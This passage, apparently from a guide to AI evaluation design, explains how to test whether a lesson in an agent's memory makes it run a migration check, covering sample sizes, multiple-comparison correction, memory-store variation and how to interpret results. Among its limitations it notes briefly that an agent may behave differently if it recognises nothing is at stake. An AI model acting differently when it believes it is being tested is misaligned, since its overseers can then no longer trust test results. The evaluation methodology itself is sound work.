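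Using the same tasks in every arm can also reduce the number of tasks needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two conditions task by task, because a task that is hard in one is usually hard in the other, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared difficulty. If the tasks' rates in two arms had a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula would give about 23 tasks instead of 37. Nobody knows this correlation in advance, so 37 is the safer number.

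The calculation covers one comparison, which should be between the agent's own memory and the same store with the lesson erased. Comparing the agent's own memory with all five other arms makes a false alarm more likely. Holm's method, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies to such cases, tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, this stricter level is 1%, and the test would need 54 tasks to have 80% power.

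A finding of no difference also needs a margin. If the agent runs the check in 20% of runs both with and without the lesson, the estimated difference is zero, but with 185 runs per arm it is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The team could conclude that the lesson had no large effect, but it couldn't rule out a rise from 20% to 30%.

### What the design cannot settle

If all of these runs use a single memory store, the result applies only to that store. Another agent with the same software might have broken the same service and written a worse lesson, or none. The tester can reduce this problem by repeating the learning phase five times to produce five stores, then using a different one for each of a task's five runs. Five stores are still a small sample, so the tester should report the results for each one separately.

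The model in this example already does the check in one run out of five, so it evidently knows what a migration check is. The test can show that the lesson makes the agent do the check more often, but not whether the lesson taught the agent something new or reminded it of something it knew. To tell which, the tester would need a rule that no model could have seen in training, as in the island experiment with Eko. No test result can settle whether the note counts as part of the agent.

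The simulated service is another limitation. An agent may behave differently if it recognises that nothing is at stake, and the 37 tasks may not resemble the team's real requests. Once the agent is in use, the team can compare the agent's logs with the test results, although ordinary work has no erased or placebo arm.

### From results to conclusions

Two results would stop the interpretation early. If the agent rarely runs the check even under direct instruction, the obstacle isn't its memory. If it runs the check just as often after the tester has erased the lesson, the behaviour comes from somewhere else, such as another entry or the model's training. Otherwise, the pattern across the tests points to one of these conclusions, and the last can apply together with either of the two before it:

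| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent runs the check about as often with its own memory as with the placebo or the erased lesson, even after a reminder | A label without effect |
| The agent states the rule when asked, or follows it after a reminder, but runs the check no more often on uncued tasks | A stored fact |
| The agent runs the check much more often on near tasks, and the increase disappears when the tester erases the lesson; far tasks show little or no increase | A procedure that depends on its note and applies to familiar work |
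| The increase also appears on far tasks, and the agent leaves the check out where it would be wrong | A procedure that transfers, even if it still depends on its note |
| The agent runs the check where it would be wrong, or keeps using the old command after the tool changes, more often than without the lesson | A habit that outlasts its conditions |
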